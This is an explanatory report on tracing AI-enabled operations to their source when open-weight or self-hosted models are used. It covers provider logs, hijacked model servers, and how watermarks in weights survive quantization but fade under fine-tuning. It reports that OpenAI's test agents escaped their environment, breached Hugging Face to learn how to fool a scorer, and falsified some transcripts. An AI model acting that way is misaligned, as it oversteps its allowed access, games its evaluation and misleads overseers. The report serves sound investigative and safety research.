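# Attributing AI-Enabled Operations Run on Open-Weight and Self-Hosted Models

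## What output-based attribution needs and what self-hosting changes

Attribution, in security work, means tracing a hostile act to whoever carried it out. When the act involved artificial intelligence, investigators may also have the text, images or commands that an AI model produced. Output-based attribution means trying to identify which model produced that material, either by examining it or by matching it to the records of the company that ran the model. This approach is much better suited to models that people use over the internet, on a company's servers, than to models that anyone can download and run in private. Some covert operations already use downloadable models.

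One of them is CopyCop, a Russian influence network. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reports that the network set up more than 300 websites that year, most of them posing as news outlets. An investigator who comes across such a site needs to find out four things.

1. Did the operation use AI at all? Almost certainly, in the judgement of Recorded Future: a language model had rewritten articles from real news outlets.
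2. Which model? "Likely" an uncensored variant of Llama 3, a model that Meta lets anyone download.
3. Whose copy of the model? The US Treasury, in a sanctions notice, pointed to a server that the Moscow-based Center for Geopolitical Expertise had built to avoid foreign web hosts that would block its work.
4. Which operator, meaning the person, group or state behind the operation? "Very likely" a US citizen in Moscow, with support from the same centre and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

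Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. CopyCop used an American model but had Russian sponsors. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 could identify the exact models used in a series of 25 intrusion operations in August and September 2026, but tied the activity to Chinese intelligence collection with only moderate confidence, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026).

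Research on AI-generated images separates the tasks in a similar way. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) reserves "detection" for telling real images from generated ones and "source attribution" for naming the generator. *IncreFA* (2026) treats source attribution as the harder problem. Naming the model still does not identify who is responsible. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that act on someone's behalf, distinguishes the model from the customer account that sent it requests, and the account from the operator who holds it.

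### Weights, hosting and modification

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, though its developer may keep the training code and data private. Swissinfo's *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web* lists Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen as open-weight models and reserves "open source" for models such as Apertus and OLMo, whose developers also publish the training code and information about the data. The difference hardly matters for attribution, because the weights and some freely available software are enough to run either kind of model.

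A hosted model runs on the servers of its developer or another company, and users send requests to it over the internet. Self-hosting means running a model on hardware that the user owns or rents and controls. Open-weight models can be used either way. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* tells corporate clients that they can run an open-weight model themselves or pay a "managed inference" company to run it for them. Chocron and colleagues name OpenRouter and Fireworks AI as such companies and note that requests to them still pass through a vendor and are tied to an account. Users of open-weight models therefore avoid a vendor's request records only by self-hosting.

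Anyone who holds a model's weights can also change them. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data, for example to teach it a specialist task or a tone of voice, or to stop it refusing requests. The original is then called the base model and the result a derivative. Merging combines the weights of two or more parent models, in the simplest case by averaging them. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, but this introduces small rounding errors. Pruning removes weights that contribute little. Distillation trains a new model to imitate the outputs of an old one, and the new model may pick up much of the old one's behaviour without containing any of its weights.

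Most people who modify open-weight models have nothing to hide. A hobbyist might quantize a model so that it fits on a home computer and unintentionally destroy evidence of the model's identity. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for identifying language models, therefore tests separately whether such evidence survives ordinary changes and whether it survives deliberate attempts to destroy it.

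### Three kinds of output evidence

The most informative output-based evidence is a match with provider logs, because it brings an investigator closest to the operator. Chocron and colleagues assume that a hosting company records the input, output, time, session and account for every request. An investigator who has a suspicious text, and some idea of when the model wrote it, can ask the company to search for it. A match identifies the account, and with the right legal process the investigator can then obtain whatever the company knows about its customer.

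Output-based attribution is difficult because the victim sees only what the agent did, while the company running the model sees only the account and what happens within its own service. When agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its side while OpenAI separately noticed something odd in its evaluation. Chocron and colleagues recount that the attack was attributed only when the two investigations were brought together. Matching logs therefore requires an outside company that keeps records and is willing to check them, and a self-hosting operator has no such company. Cooley notes that responsibility for monitoring use passes to whoever deploys the model. That is sensible advice for a legitimate business, but it does not help when the deployer is the suspect.

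A watermark is a pattern deliberately added to a model's output. Text models generate text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the best-known scheme, the software that picks each token first uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a new "green" list and "red" list, then makes green tokens more likely to be picked. Someone with the key can later reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens. Marked text contains more of them than unmarked text, which has about as many as chance predicts.

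This requires software that adds the mark. In the green-list scheme, the software adds the watermark as it picks tokens, and the weights contain no trace of it, so a user who runs the same weights with other software gets unmarked text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem for openly released models and describe attempts to train the mark into the weights instead. Watermarking is no more reliable for images. *IncreFA* points out that image watermarks depend on the cooperation of model developers, and according to *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, most images in circulation carry none.

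Chocron and colleagues argue that even a working watermark can at best identify the model that wrote a text, leaving the account unknown. This is true when all customers share the same watermark. A provider could in principle give each customer a separate key, but somebody would have to keep a list of which customer has which key, so the evidence would again depend on a provider's records.

Attribution by style has the fewest requirements, since it needs no secret key and no help from the developer. Models have unplanned habits in their word choice, syntax and the structure of their answers. A researcher collects samples from a set of candidate models and trains a classifier on them to identify which candidate's output a disputed text most resembles. Liu and colleagues report studies in which such classifiers distinguished the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, even after rewriting and translation.

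Output-based attribution needs the model to stay the same between the day the researcher samples it and the day the operator uses it, and the model must be among the candidates. *IncreFA* criticises most image classifiers for assuming a closed list of known generators. A privately fine-tuned derivative won't be on any such list, and the classifier will return the name of the nearest model it knows, which is worse than returning no answer. Prompts and software settings also shift a model's style. Liu and colleagues conclude that stylistic evidence is easiest to defend as probabilistic, whereas a watermark with a secret key can aim at something closer to proof.

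Suppose, though, that an investigator identifies the model beyond doubt. For a hosted model the provider can take over from there. For a self-hosted one, the question of whose copy it was remains open, and a line of arithmetic shows why. Let A and B be two people who could have produced a text t. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them after reading the text are

$$\frac{P(A \mid t)}{P(B \mid t)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(t \mid A)}{P(t \mid B)}$$

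If A and B run the same weights with the same settings and the same prompt, each is equally likely to get the text t, so the last fraction equals 1 and the odds do not change. In practice their prompts will differ, and a text may well reveal its author's language, interests or carelessness, but investigators have always used such clues, which do not depend on identifying the model.

If A has fine-tuned the model, A's copy produces t with a different probability from B's, and the fraction moves away from 1. However, the investigator needs A's copy to calculate the fraction. Fine-tuning could make a model easier to identify once somebody has seized the files, even though it makes the model harder to recognise from outside.

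### Why open-weight models are hard to track

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why the spread and use of open-weight models are hard to follow. The paper covers risk management in general, but most of its reasons apply directly to attribution.

Developers of closed models add external safeguards, such as filters that screen requests and answers. A developer can publish such filters alongside open weights, but anyone who has the weights can trivially switch them off. The same is true of software that adds a watermark or reports back to the developer.

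Nobody can recall model weights once they are released, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, stresses. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found it excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer who invents a better watermark therefore cannot add it to copies already in circulation. Operators who want the newest abilities would eventually move to marked models, but those who want only passable news articles have little reason to move. CopyCop, for example, appears to have made do with a model of only eight billion parameters.

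Self-hosting also removes central monitoring. A developer who controls access can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts. Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes the discovery partly to the company's oversight of a closed system. Such misuse need not leave any public output. If the same people had used a model on their own machine, outsiders would have had no article, image or attack to analyse, and output-based attribution would have been impossible.

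The last difficulty is the long supply chain. One group trains a model, another fine-tunes it, and a third merges or compresses the result and puts it up for download, often in a different country. Casper and colleagues observe that this makes it hard to say who is accountable for harm. An investigator also wants to know both the base model and what has happened to it since release. None of the developers' technical reports and model cards that Casper and colleagues surveyed mentioned methods for tracing a model's provenance.

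### What an agreement would ask of attribution

States might want attribution for the same reason they want inspectors, to check whether the other side is keeping its word. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a possible agreement on AI between rival states, similar to an arms control agreement. Its rules could include a list of forbidden uses, which might include covert influence campaigns, fraud and ransom, and help for unapproved users with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear matters. Cankaya adds that which rules are negotiated will depend largely on whether the parties can verify them.

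To enforce a ban on covert influence campaigns, a state has to show that a campaign took place and that it used AI. It then has to show that the other party ran the campaign, or knowingly let someone run it. The provider's records might be enough to show both if the model is closed. If the model is open-weight, the accused can reply that anyone could have downloaded it. This is often true, and an accuser who has only a stylistic match cannot rebut it. A test that wrongly flags even a small share of innocent cases could also start a dispute between governments over a violation that never happened.

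The usual AI verification tools may not solve the attribution problem that self-hosting creates. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, describes a scheme that relies on special hardware inside data centres and on a shared data centre that both sides trust. This could work for the training of large models, but it seems ill suited to a rented server that rewrites news articles. Banning open-weight models would not be a simple solution either, since existing copies would remain. CBS News reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in a July letter not to prohibit such models.

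An operation run on a self-hosted model can still leave evidence. A network of fake news sites needs domain names, servers and money, and an intrusion leaves traces on the victim's machines. But a private conversation with a model about pathogens may leave no evidence beyond the operator's own computer. How far an agreement can rely on attribution depends on which kinds of evidence remain when an operator self-hosts, and for which operations.

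## Records kept by AI providers and what is lost without them

An investigator who matches a suspicious text or command to a provider's logs learns which account generated it. Identifying the operator behind that account takes more work and can fail at several points, even when the model is closed.

The provider starts with the request records that Chocron and colleagues describe. One AI agent session may contain thousands of commands and the reasoning the model wrote before issuing them. A provider can therefore see evidence that victims cannot. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, using its Claude Code tool to attack around thirty organisations at once. AI agents automated roughly 80–90% of the operation. The victims would have struggled to estimate that figure even if they had shared their evidence, because an intrusion log lists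 what an attacker did but not whether a person or a model decided to do it.

Some of this evidence is hard to share in a standard format. In 2026 Anthropic classified 13,873 observations of malicious activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques that security analysts use to compare cases. Every observation fitted a category, but the catalogue has none for a model that runs a whole attack by itself or changes its plan midway, behaviour that Anthropic thinks distinguishes the most dangerous actors.

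Someone also has to notice the abuse, and providers screen requests for it automatically. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach describes classifiers in the company's public products that are meant to stop high-risk cyber activity.

If a victim complains first, the provider can search only the records it still has. OpenAI's investigators, who began work on 19 July 2026, could reconstruct what individual agents had done on 8 May, about ten weeks earlier. But these were internal research records, and a company has more reason to delete its customers' private conversations. If the provider has deleted a prompt by the time a victim finds the output, the investigator is no better off than with a self-hosted model.

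Accounts do not reliably identify the people using them. One operator may open many accounts, so a provider has to group them by shared payment details, network addresses or habits. It is harder to tell apart several people using the same account. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an attacker took over a company's cloud account in May 2026 and sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes. Many of the requests seemed to come from customers to whom the attacker was reselling access, rather than from the attacker or the company that held the account.

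Another security company, Pillar Security, found a seller offering stolen access to more than 30 model providers at steep discounts, according to Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026). Buyers could pay with cryptocurrency or PayPal. A provider that searched its logs for one of these buyers would find the name of the person whose password was stolen. To identify the buyer, an investigator would then need the seller's customer list or PayPal's records.

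The last step is to get the evidence to a government. A provider can volunteer it, as Anthropic did when it reported accounts whose activity could have supported biological weapons development. The provider's own government can also demand it. A foreign government usually has to rely on the provider's goodwill or on help from its home country.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 illustrates how much a victim can work out without a provider's records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. The company used AI to analyse the log in hours rather than days, and established the timeline, which credentials were stolen and which of the attacker's actions were decoys. It also concluded that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack, probably using software built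 for security research.

Hugging Face could not name the model, and did not even know whether the attacker had used a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without any.

The evidence that an AI agent was responsible came from the attacker's behaviour. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* lists the signs that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, compiled with Hugging Face's help. The attacker repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed brilliant moves with pointless ones, took routes no human would bother with and filled thousands of lines with invented log text. These signs are good reasons to suspect an agent but much weaker evidence of which model it used, since any capable model might behave this way. Help Net Security also warns that the signs may change as models improve.

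OpenAI had the information needed to identify the attacker but did not realize it. It had been running its models as agents, with some safeguards switched off, on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted the company, but only as a customer worried about its own data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

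On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity involving internal credentials. Investigators traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but had no reason yet to connect it with Hugging Face. They then found that the agents had been storing files in an account on an outside platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Among those files were Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have them replaced. Three details matched:

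- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials while responding to the attack.
- The name of an OpenAI server had turned up in Hugging Face's investigation.
- So had the same Organization 1 account.

The next day OpenAI (2026) publicly identified the attackers as its own GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

The investigators matched stolen credentials, a server name and a storage account, all of which would have been just as useful if OpenAI had been testing an open-weight model. None of the three matches involved the style of a model's output, and nobody detected a watermark. The investigators found the operator first, and the operator then looked up the model, which is the reverse of the usual order.

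This is encouraging for cases that involve self-hosted models, but the result depended heavily on the operator's cooperation. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server, but could not tell from that alone whether OpenAI was the attacker or another victim whose machine the attacker had used. The second was a real possibility, because the agents themselves used exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, and OpenAI later counted four accounts on four other services that they had accessed during the incident. OpenAI telephoned Hugging Face to compare credentials, which an operator with something to hide would not have done.

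A provider can have complete records and still miss an attack if nobody is looking for one. Even OpenAI was slow to make the connection. On 27 June it had investigated suspicious activity from the same series of tests, and its on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. It investigated again after an outage on 4 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company resumed work believing it had fixed the problem. OpenAI admits that some of the early signals could have led to a quicker response.

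Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it could tell from its records, as Hugging Face could not from its own, which of the two models had taken particular steps and that the unreleased one had done most of the work. OpenAI's records also led to a different view of the likely motive. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions and concluded that the agent was trying to steal the test's solutions, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had over a thousand full transcripts from OpenAI, including the agents' written reasoning, and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

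The difference would matter a great deal if the victim were a state, because a government deciding how to respond to an intrusion needs to know whether another government ordered it. In this case, the best evidence that nobody did is in OpenAI's files. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining such evidence, under terms that let the company redact non-public information from what they published. They reported no important redactions beyond those they noted. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. A rival government would probably want more access before accepting that an attack had been an accident.

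### Five ways to run a model

In its own investigation, Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face saw this as an advantage because the attacker's data and the stolen credentials never left its systems. An operator who self-hosts gets the same privacy, and Z.ai would have had no record of what either of them did with the model.

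The table compares five arrangements. The entries for rented and owned hardware follow from who controls the software, and individual companies may keep more or fewer records than the table shows.

| Arrangement | What record exists | Who holds it | Can a foreign investigator get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Prompts, outputs, times, sessions, account and payment details | The developer | Often, if the developer or its government is willing to help |
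| Open-weight model on a third party's service | Potentially the same, but the model's developer sees none of it | The hosting company | Depends on the host's country and on how long the host keeps records |
| Rented processors | Account, payments and hours of use, but normally no prompts or outputs | The rental company; the operator holds the rest | Perhaps, but it may show only that someone rented computing power |
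| Owned hardware | Whatever the operator's software happens to save | The operator | Only by seizing or breaking into the machine, or through an informant |
| Someone else's hijacked server | Prompts, outputs and network addresses, if the owner logs them | The owner, who is a victim | Often, if the investigator can find the owner and the owner kept logs |

The biggest loss of records comes between the second and third rows. A hosting company handles every prompt, whereas a company that rents out processors supplies only the machine, and the customer decides what to run on it. Identity checks on cloud customers can help establish who rented the machine, but they do not recover the prompts.

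Even the rental record can point to the wrong person. During the Hugging Face breach, one of OpenAI's agents broke into an application that somebody else was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Modal's customer records would presumably have led an investigator to the application's owner, who had nothing to do with the attack.

Use of an open-weight model may still be logged, because many people pay a hosting company to run these models, which is easier than buying and maintaining the hardware. An investigator who learns that an operation used GLM-5.2 should therefore ask whether a hosting company ran the model before giving up on provider records. Hosts are also useful to investigators because, as OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* points out, they can monitor for abuse and are legally identifiable parties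 whom others can hold to account.

Where the host is based may matter more than whether the weights are public. A closed model hosted in an uncooperative country is no easier to investigate than an open-weight one hosted there. OpenMined notes that Chinese open-weight models have spread around the world without Chinese companies having to run the servers. Records of the same model's use could therefore be in California, in Shanghai or nowhere. An American investigator could probably get the records in California, but getting those in Shanghai would require help from Chinese authorities, who would have little reason to give it if the operation served China's interests. Some operations have used DeepSeek and similar models, and for these, who hosted the model matters at least as much as who made it.

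Operators can also split their work between hosts. Businesses already do this for ordinary reasons. OpenMined cites a survey of chief information officers at 100 companies in which 37% said they used five or more models, and software can choose a different model for each request. An operation that did the same would leave each provider with a record of only part of the work. One company might see a request to translate an article and another a request to shorten it, and neither request would look like propaganda. If the most revealing step ran on the operator's own machine, no provider would see it.

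### Hijacked model servers

The last arrangement in the table requires no hardware, account or payment. Many people who self-host a model connect it to the internet without setting a password, so anyone who finds the server can use it. Ollama, a popular program for self-hosting models, does not ask for a password by default. Infobae reports that the security companies SentinelLabs and Censys found 175,000 publicly accessible Ollama servers in 130 countries. About half could carry out automated actions as well as generate text.

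In October 2026 the security company Symantec published an unusually detailed account of an attempt to exploit such servers. The company had set up a honeypot, a decoy that looks like an unprotected AI service and records what visitors send to it. That summer an operator mistook the decoy for a real model and sent it a complete set of instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes an agent with about 74 tools, designed to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The agent was meant to scan the internet for targets, break into them, steal passwords and databases, and install software that mines cryptocurrency for the operator.

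The hijacked model would have done the planning, while its owner paid for the computing. Symantec's researchers also point out that the operator stays anonymous and need not worry about a provider closing the account.

Symantec's evidence shows a planned attack rather than a successful one, because the honeypot did not run any of the tools. The honeypot also received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* explains that most of these were scans for open servers, attempts to use stolen keys and searches for exposed configuration files. The figure therefore shows how quickly strangers find an unprotected model, but not how many of them go on to attack anyone.

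Other companies have seen similar activity. Sysdig (2026), which sells cloud security software, observed an attacker on 12 June 2026 using an exposed model as the "brain" of an automated hacking tool. Zenity Labs recorded three operators in its own honeypots between March and May. Infobae reports that one of them sent 140,000 characters of instructions, which the honeypot recorded, for attacking a French auction site and told the model to keep the attack tool's name out of every log.

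A hijacked server can hold better evidence than the target of the attack, because it receives the operator's full instructions while the target sees only the commands that reach it. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, which republishes a report from the SANS Internet Storm Center, describes a decoy that received somebody's entire coding session, including earlier messages, file contents and the names of folders on the user's computer. According to a ThreatCluster summary of their work, Zenity's researchers came closer to identifying an operator. One visitor's software automatically attached a username from GitHub, a code-sharing site, which led them to an anonymous account that probably belonged to the operator.

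These findings come from decoys that experts built to record everything. An owner who never set a password has probably not set up careful logging either, and may not know that anyone else is using the server. Network addresses are of limited help because operators can change them easily. A day after Symantec's decoy received the main set of instructions, it received a second request, from a different address, to decode a hidden script that turned out to install mining software. An owner whose server stored only addresses would have had little reason to connect the two.

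Some hijacked servers are gateways, which pass requests on to a commercial model that the owner pays for. The commercial provider then also has a record, but it is in the owner's name. An investigator who relied on it would accuse the victim, and if the victim were in another country, one government could accuse another because of an unprotected server. A guilty government could also claim that strangers had hijacked its server. With 175,000 exposed servers worldwide, this claim would be hard to dismiss without good logs from the server, which the accused government would hold.

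## Watermarks in models whose weights are public

An investigator who has a suspicious text and the right secret key can test for a watermark without provider logs or knowing who ran the model. But watermarks usually come from software that a self-hosting operator doesn't have to run, so researchers have tried to build them into the weights instead. These marks survive compression well, but further training often weakens them until a detector misses most texts.

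### The green-list watermark and its detector

The green-list scheme comes from a 2023 paper by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, and Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, describe its details. At each position in a text, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Separate software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. To add the watermark, the software takes these extra steps before each draw:

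1. It feeds the secret key and the preceding token or tokens into a pseudorandom function, whose results look random but are always the same for the same input.
2. It uses the result to put a fixed fraction of the vocabulary, γ, on the green list.
3. It adds a small amount, δ, to the score of every green token.

Adding δ to a token's score multiplies its odds against any red token by e^δ. If γ = 0.25, δ = 1 and all tokens start out equally likely, the chance of drawing a green token rises from 25% to about 48%. The effect is smaller in real text, because sometimes only one word fits and the software will pick it whatever its colour.

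To test a text of T tokens, the detector counts the green ones, G. An unmarked text should contain about γT of them, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). The detector measures how many standard deviations the count lies above that average:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

If each word counts as one token and γ = 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 words should have about 50 green words, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. A text with 90 green words has z ≈ 6.5, which fewer than one unmarked text in ten billion would reach by chance. A text with 58 has z ≈ 1.3, which roughly one unmarked text in ten would reach.

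An investigator sets the detection threshold by choosing a false positive rate. In this example, the threshold is 61 green words for a 5% rate and 65 for a 1% rate. Detection rates mean little without the corresponding false positive rate, because researchers who use 5% will report higher detection rates than those who use 1%.

The weights only supply the scores, so someone who runs them with ordinary software gets text with about 50 green words in 200 and may not know that a watermark exists. A company that hosts an open-weight model could add a watermark to its customers' text, but it would also have their requests to search.

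### Putting the mark into the weights

To mark the output of a self-hosted model, a developer has to change the weights so that ordinary software produces watermarked text.

One method is to train the model to imitate a watermarked copy of itself. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, describe a version that Gu and colleagues introduced in 2024. The original model, with the marking software switched on, acts as a teacher. Training then adjusts the student's weights until its own probabilities, without any marking software, come close to the teacher's shifted ones. Formally, the training minimises

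$$\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(p_{\text{teacher}}) \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}\big)$$

where f is the shift that the watermark makes, the sum runs over the positions in a text, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The student picks up the teacher's preference for green tokens, so the old detector still works. This need not be expensive. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, marked a Llama model of eight billion parameters this way in about four hours on four graphics processors.

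A developer can also edit the weights directly. Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, add random noise to the biases of the model's last layer. A bias is a fixed amount added to a token's score in every context, so the noise makes some tokens slightly more common and others slightly rarer.

GaussMark, which Block and colleagues published in 2025, adds noise to a chosen set of weights elsewhere in the model and keeps a record of the noise as the key. To test a text, the detector calculates the gradient g, the direction in which those weights would have to move to make the text more likely. It then checks whether g points the same way as the noise ε:

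$$Z = \frac{\varepsilon \cdot g}{\sigma \lVert g \rVert}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For a text unrelated to the key, Z behaves like a draw from a standard normal distribution, so an investigator knows the false positive rate in advance. *MarkTune* (2025) adds a round of fine-tuning to GaussMark, which makes the mark easier to detect at a given text quality.

OpenStamp, the method of Bakshi and colleagues, adds a matrix ΔW = GSP to the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores. P maps the internal state so that passages with similar meanings end up close together. S uses the result to choose a blend of 254 fixed green lists, and G turns that blend into boosts for individual tokens. The detector compares how likely the text is under the marked model and under the original, averaged over its T tokens:

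$$\mathrm{LLR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p_{\text{marked}}(x_t)}{p_{\text{original}}(x_t)}$$

Each probability depends on the preceding tokens. Before any changes to the model, OpenStamp's detector found the watermark in over 99% of marked texts in several collections and flagged 0.1% of unmarked texts.

The comparison requires the original last layer, which the developer must keep private because anyone with both versions could calculate the mark. OpenStamp is therefore no use for models whose original weights are already public, as Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge. Only the developer could run the detector, so an outside investigator would have to send texts to the developer for testing. The investigator would still depend partly on a company's goodwill, as with provider logs, but the developer would not need to have seen the original request.

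Stable Signature, which Fernandez and colleagues published in 2023, builds a watermark into an image generator by fine-tuning its decoder, the part that turns the model's internal representation into pixels. Every picture the decoder produces then contains a hidden binary code, which a separate network can read. If the user replaces the decoder, new pictures will not carry the code.

A match with any of these marks identifies a release of a model but not whose copy wrote the text. It also does not implicate the developer or the developer's country. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that anyone who has the weights can make the model write harmful text with the genuine watermark. An operator who wanted to cast suspicion on another country could use a marked model from there.

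### Compression and fine-tuning

Gloaguen and colleagues introduced the requirement that these watermarks survive ordinary modifications to the model. They watermarked Llama 2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, using several methods, and then modified each watermarked version. Each modified model wrote 100 news article continuations of 200 tokens each. The table gives the share of continuations in which the detector found the watermark, at a false positive rate of 5%.

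| Change to the marked model | Green list learned from a teacher | GaussMark | Noise in the last-layer biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Quantization to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 95–97% | 98–99% |
| Pruning of half the weights | 98–100% | 91–97% | Not tested |
| Merge halfway to the unmarked original | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| Merge 70% of the way to the original | 17% | 33% | 83% |
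| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% | 24% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% | 23% |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% | 51% |

With only 100 texts per test, a figure near 50% could easily be off by ten percentage points, but the gap between the compression and fine-tuning results is far larger.

Quantization and pruning did little damage to the watermarks. Gloaguen and colleagues explain that both techniques are designed to preserve the full model's behavior as closely as possible, and the watermark is part of that behavior. Casper and colleagues cite this work as evidence that quantization, pruning, merging and fine-tuning can all make watermarks undetectable. The results support this for merging and fine-tuning, but not for quantization down to 4 bits or pruning of up to half the weights. Below 4 bits, the text became too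 poor for a useful test.

Full fine-tuning on web text did much more damage to the watermarks, and none was still useful after 500 steps. Gloaguen and colleagues measured writing quality by how predictable another language model found the text, and by that measure the models wrote no worse. LoRA, a popular and lighter technique that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, did less damage. It reduced detection of the learned green list to 76% after 500 steps on web text and 52% after 2,500.

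A mark fades fastest in the kind of text that the model is fine-tuned to write. After LoRA training on mathematics, the detector still found the learned green list in 99% of news continuations, but its performance on mathematical text dropped significantly. Bakshi and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained marked Llama 2 models to follow instructions. At a false positive rate of 1%, OpenStamp's detector caught every news continuation but only 70% of answers to instructions. For the green list learned from a teacher, the detection rate was 95% for news continuations and 9% for answers.

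This makes attribution harder, because operators fine-tune models for the work they want done. If someone trained a watermarked model on thousands of propaganda articles, the mark would probably be weakest in its propaganda. The mark might still be strong in text on unrelated subjects, such as recipes, but investigators would have no reason to examine that text.

### Why fine-tuning does more damage

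*Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026) tested OpenStamp on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, using texts of 64 tokens. The detector flags a text that is at least 100 times as likely under the watermarked model as under the original. This definition means that the original model will produce such a text at most 1% of the time. In the tests, neither original model produced one in 500 attempts.

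Before any modification, the detector caught 94.8% of the marked Llama's texts and 85.4% of the marked Mistral's. Quantizing to 8 bits and pruning 30% of the weights left these rates almost unchanged, at between 85.6% and 94.8%. After 500 steps of LoRA training on web text, detection fell to 28.8% for Llama and 11.6% for Mistral. Changes to the layers before the one that contains the watermark were enough to cause this drop, since the training had not touched that layer itself.

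To explain the difference, let d be the boost that the watermark gives each token and r the change that the modification makes to each token's score. The average evidence per token then changes by approximately

$$\mathrm{Cov}(d, r)$$

This is the covariance between the boosts and the changes, weighted by how likely the marked model is to pick each token. If the changes are unrelated to the boosts, they roughly cancel out, even when they are large. If they tend to lower the scores of the boosted tokens, each word reduces the evidence.

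Pruning altered Llama's scores over a range about three-quarters as wide as fine-tuning did, but it barely affected the evidence. Across both models, quantization and pruning never reduced the evidence by more than about 0.01 units per token, or less than one unit over 64 tokens. Fine-tuning reduced it by 0.21 units per token in Llama, or about 13.5 over the whole text. The threshold is log 100, about 4.6 units, so a loss of this size leaves most texts below it. Fine-tuning plausibly has this effect because web text contains no watermark, and training on it teaches the model to stop favouring the boosted tokens.

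However, the mark had not vanished. A random text from the fine-tuned Llama still scored higher than a random text from the unmarked original 97.5% of the time, and for Mistral the figure was 93%. A lower threshold would therefore have caught many more texts. But an investigator who has never seen the operator's copy cannot measure how far its scores have fallen, and so cannot tell how low to set the threshold. Lowering it also gives up the built-in 1% limit on false positives. Shekhar and colleagues tried to derive a guaranteed upper limit on the share of texts that the detector would miss, but they got an uninformative 100% in every case.

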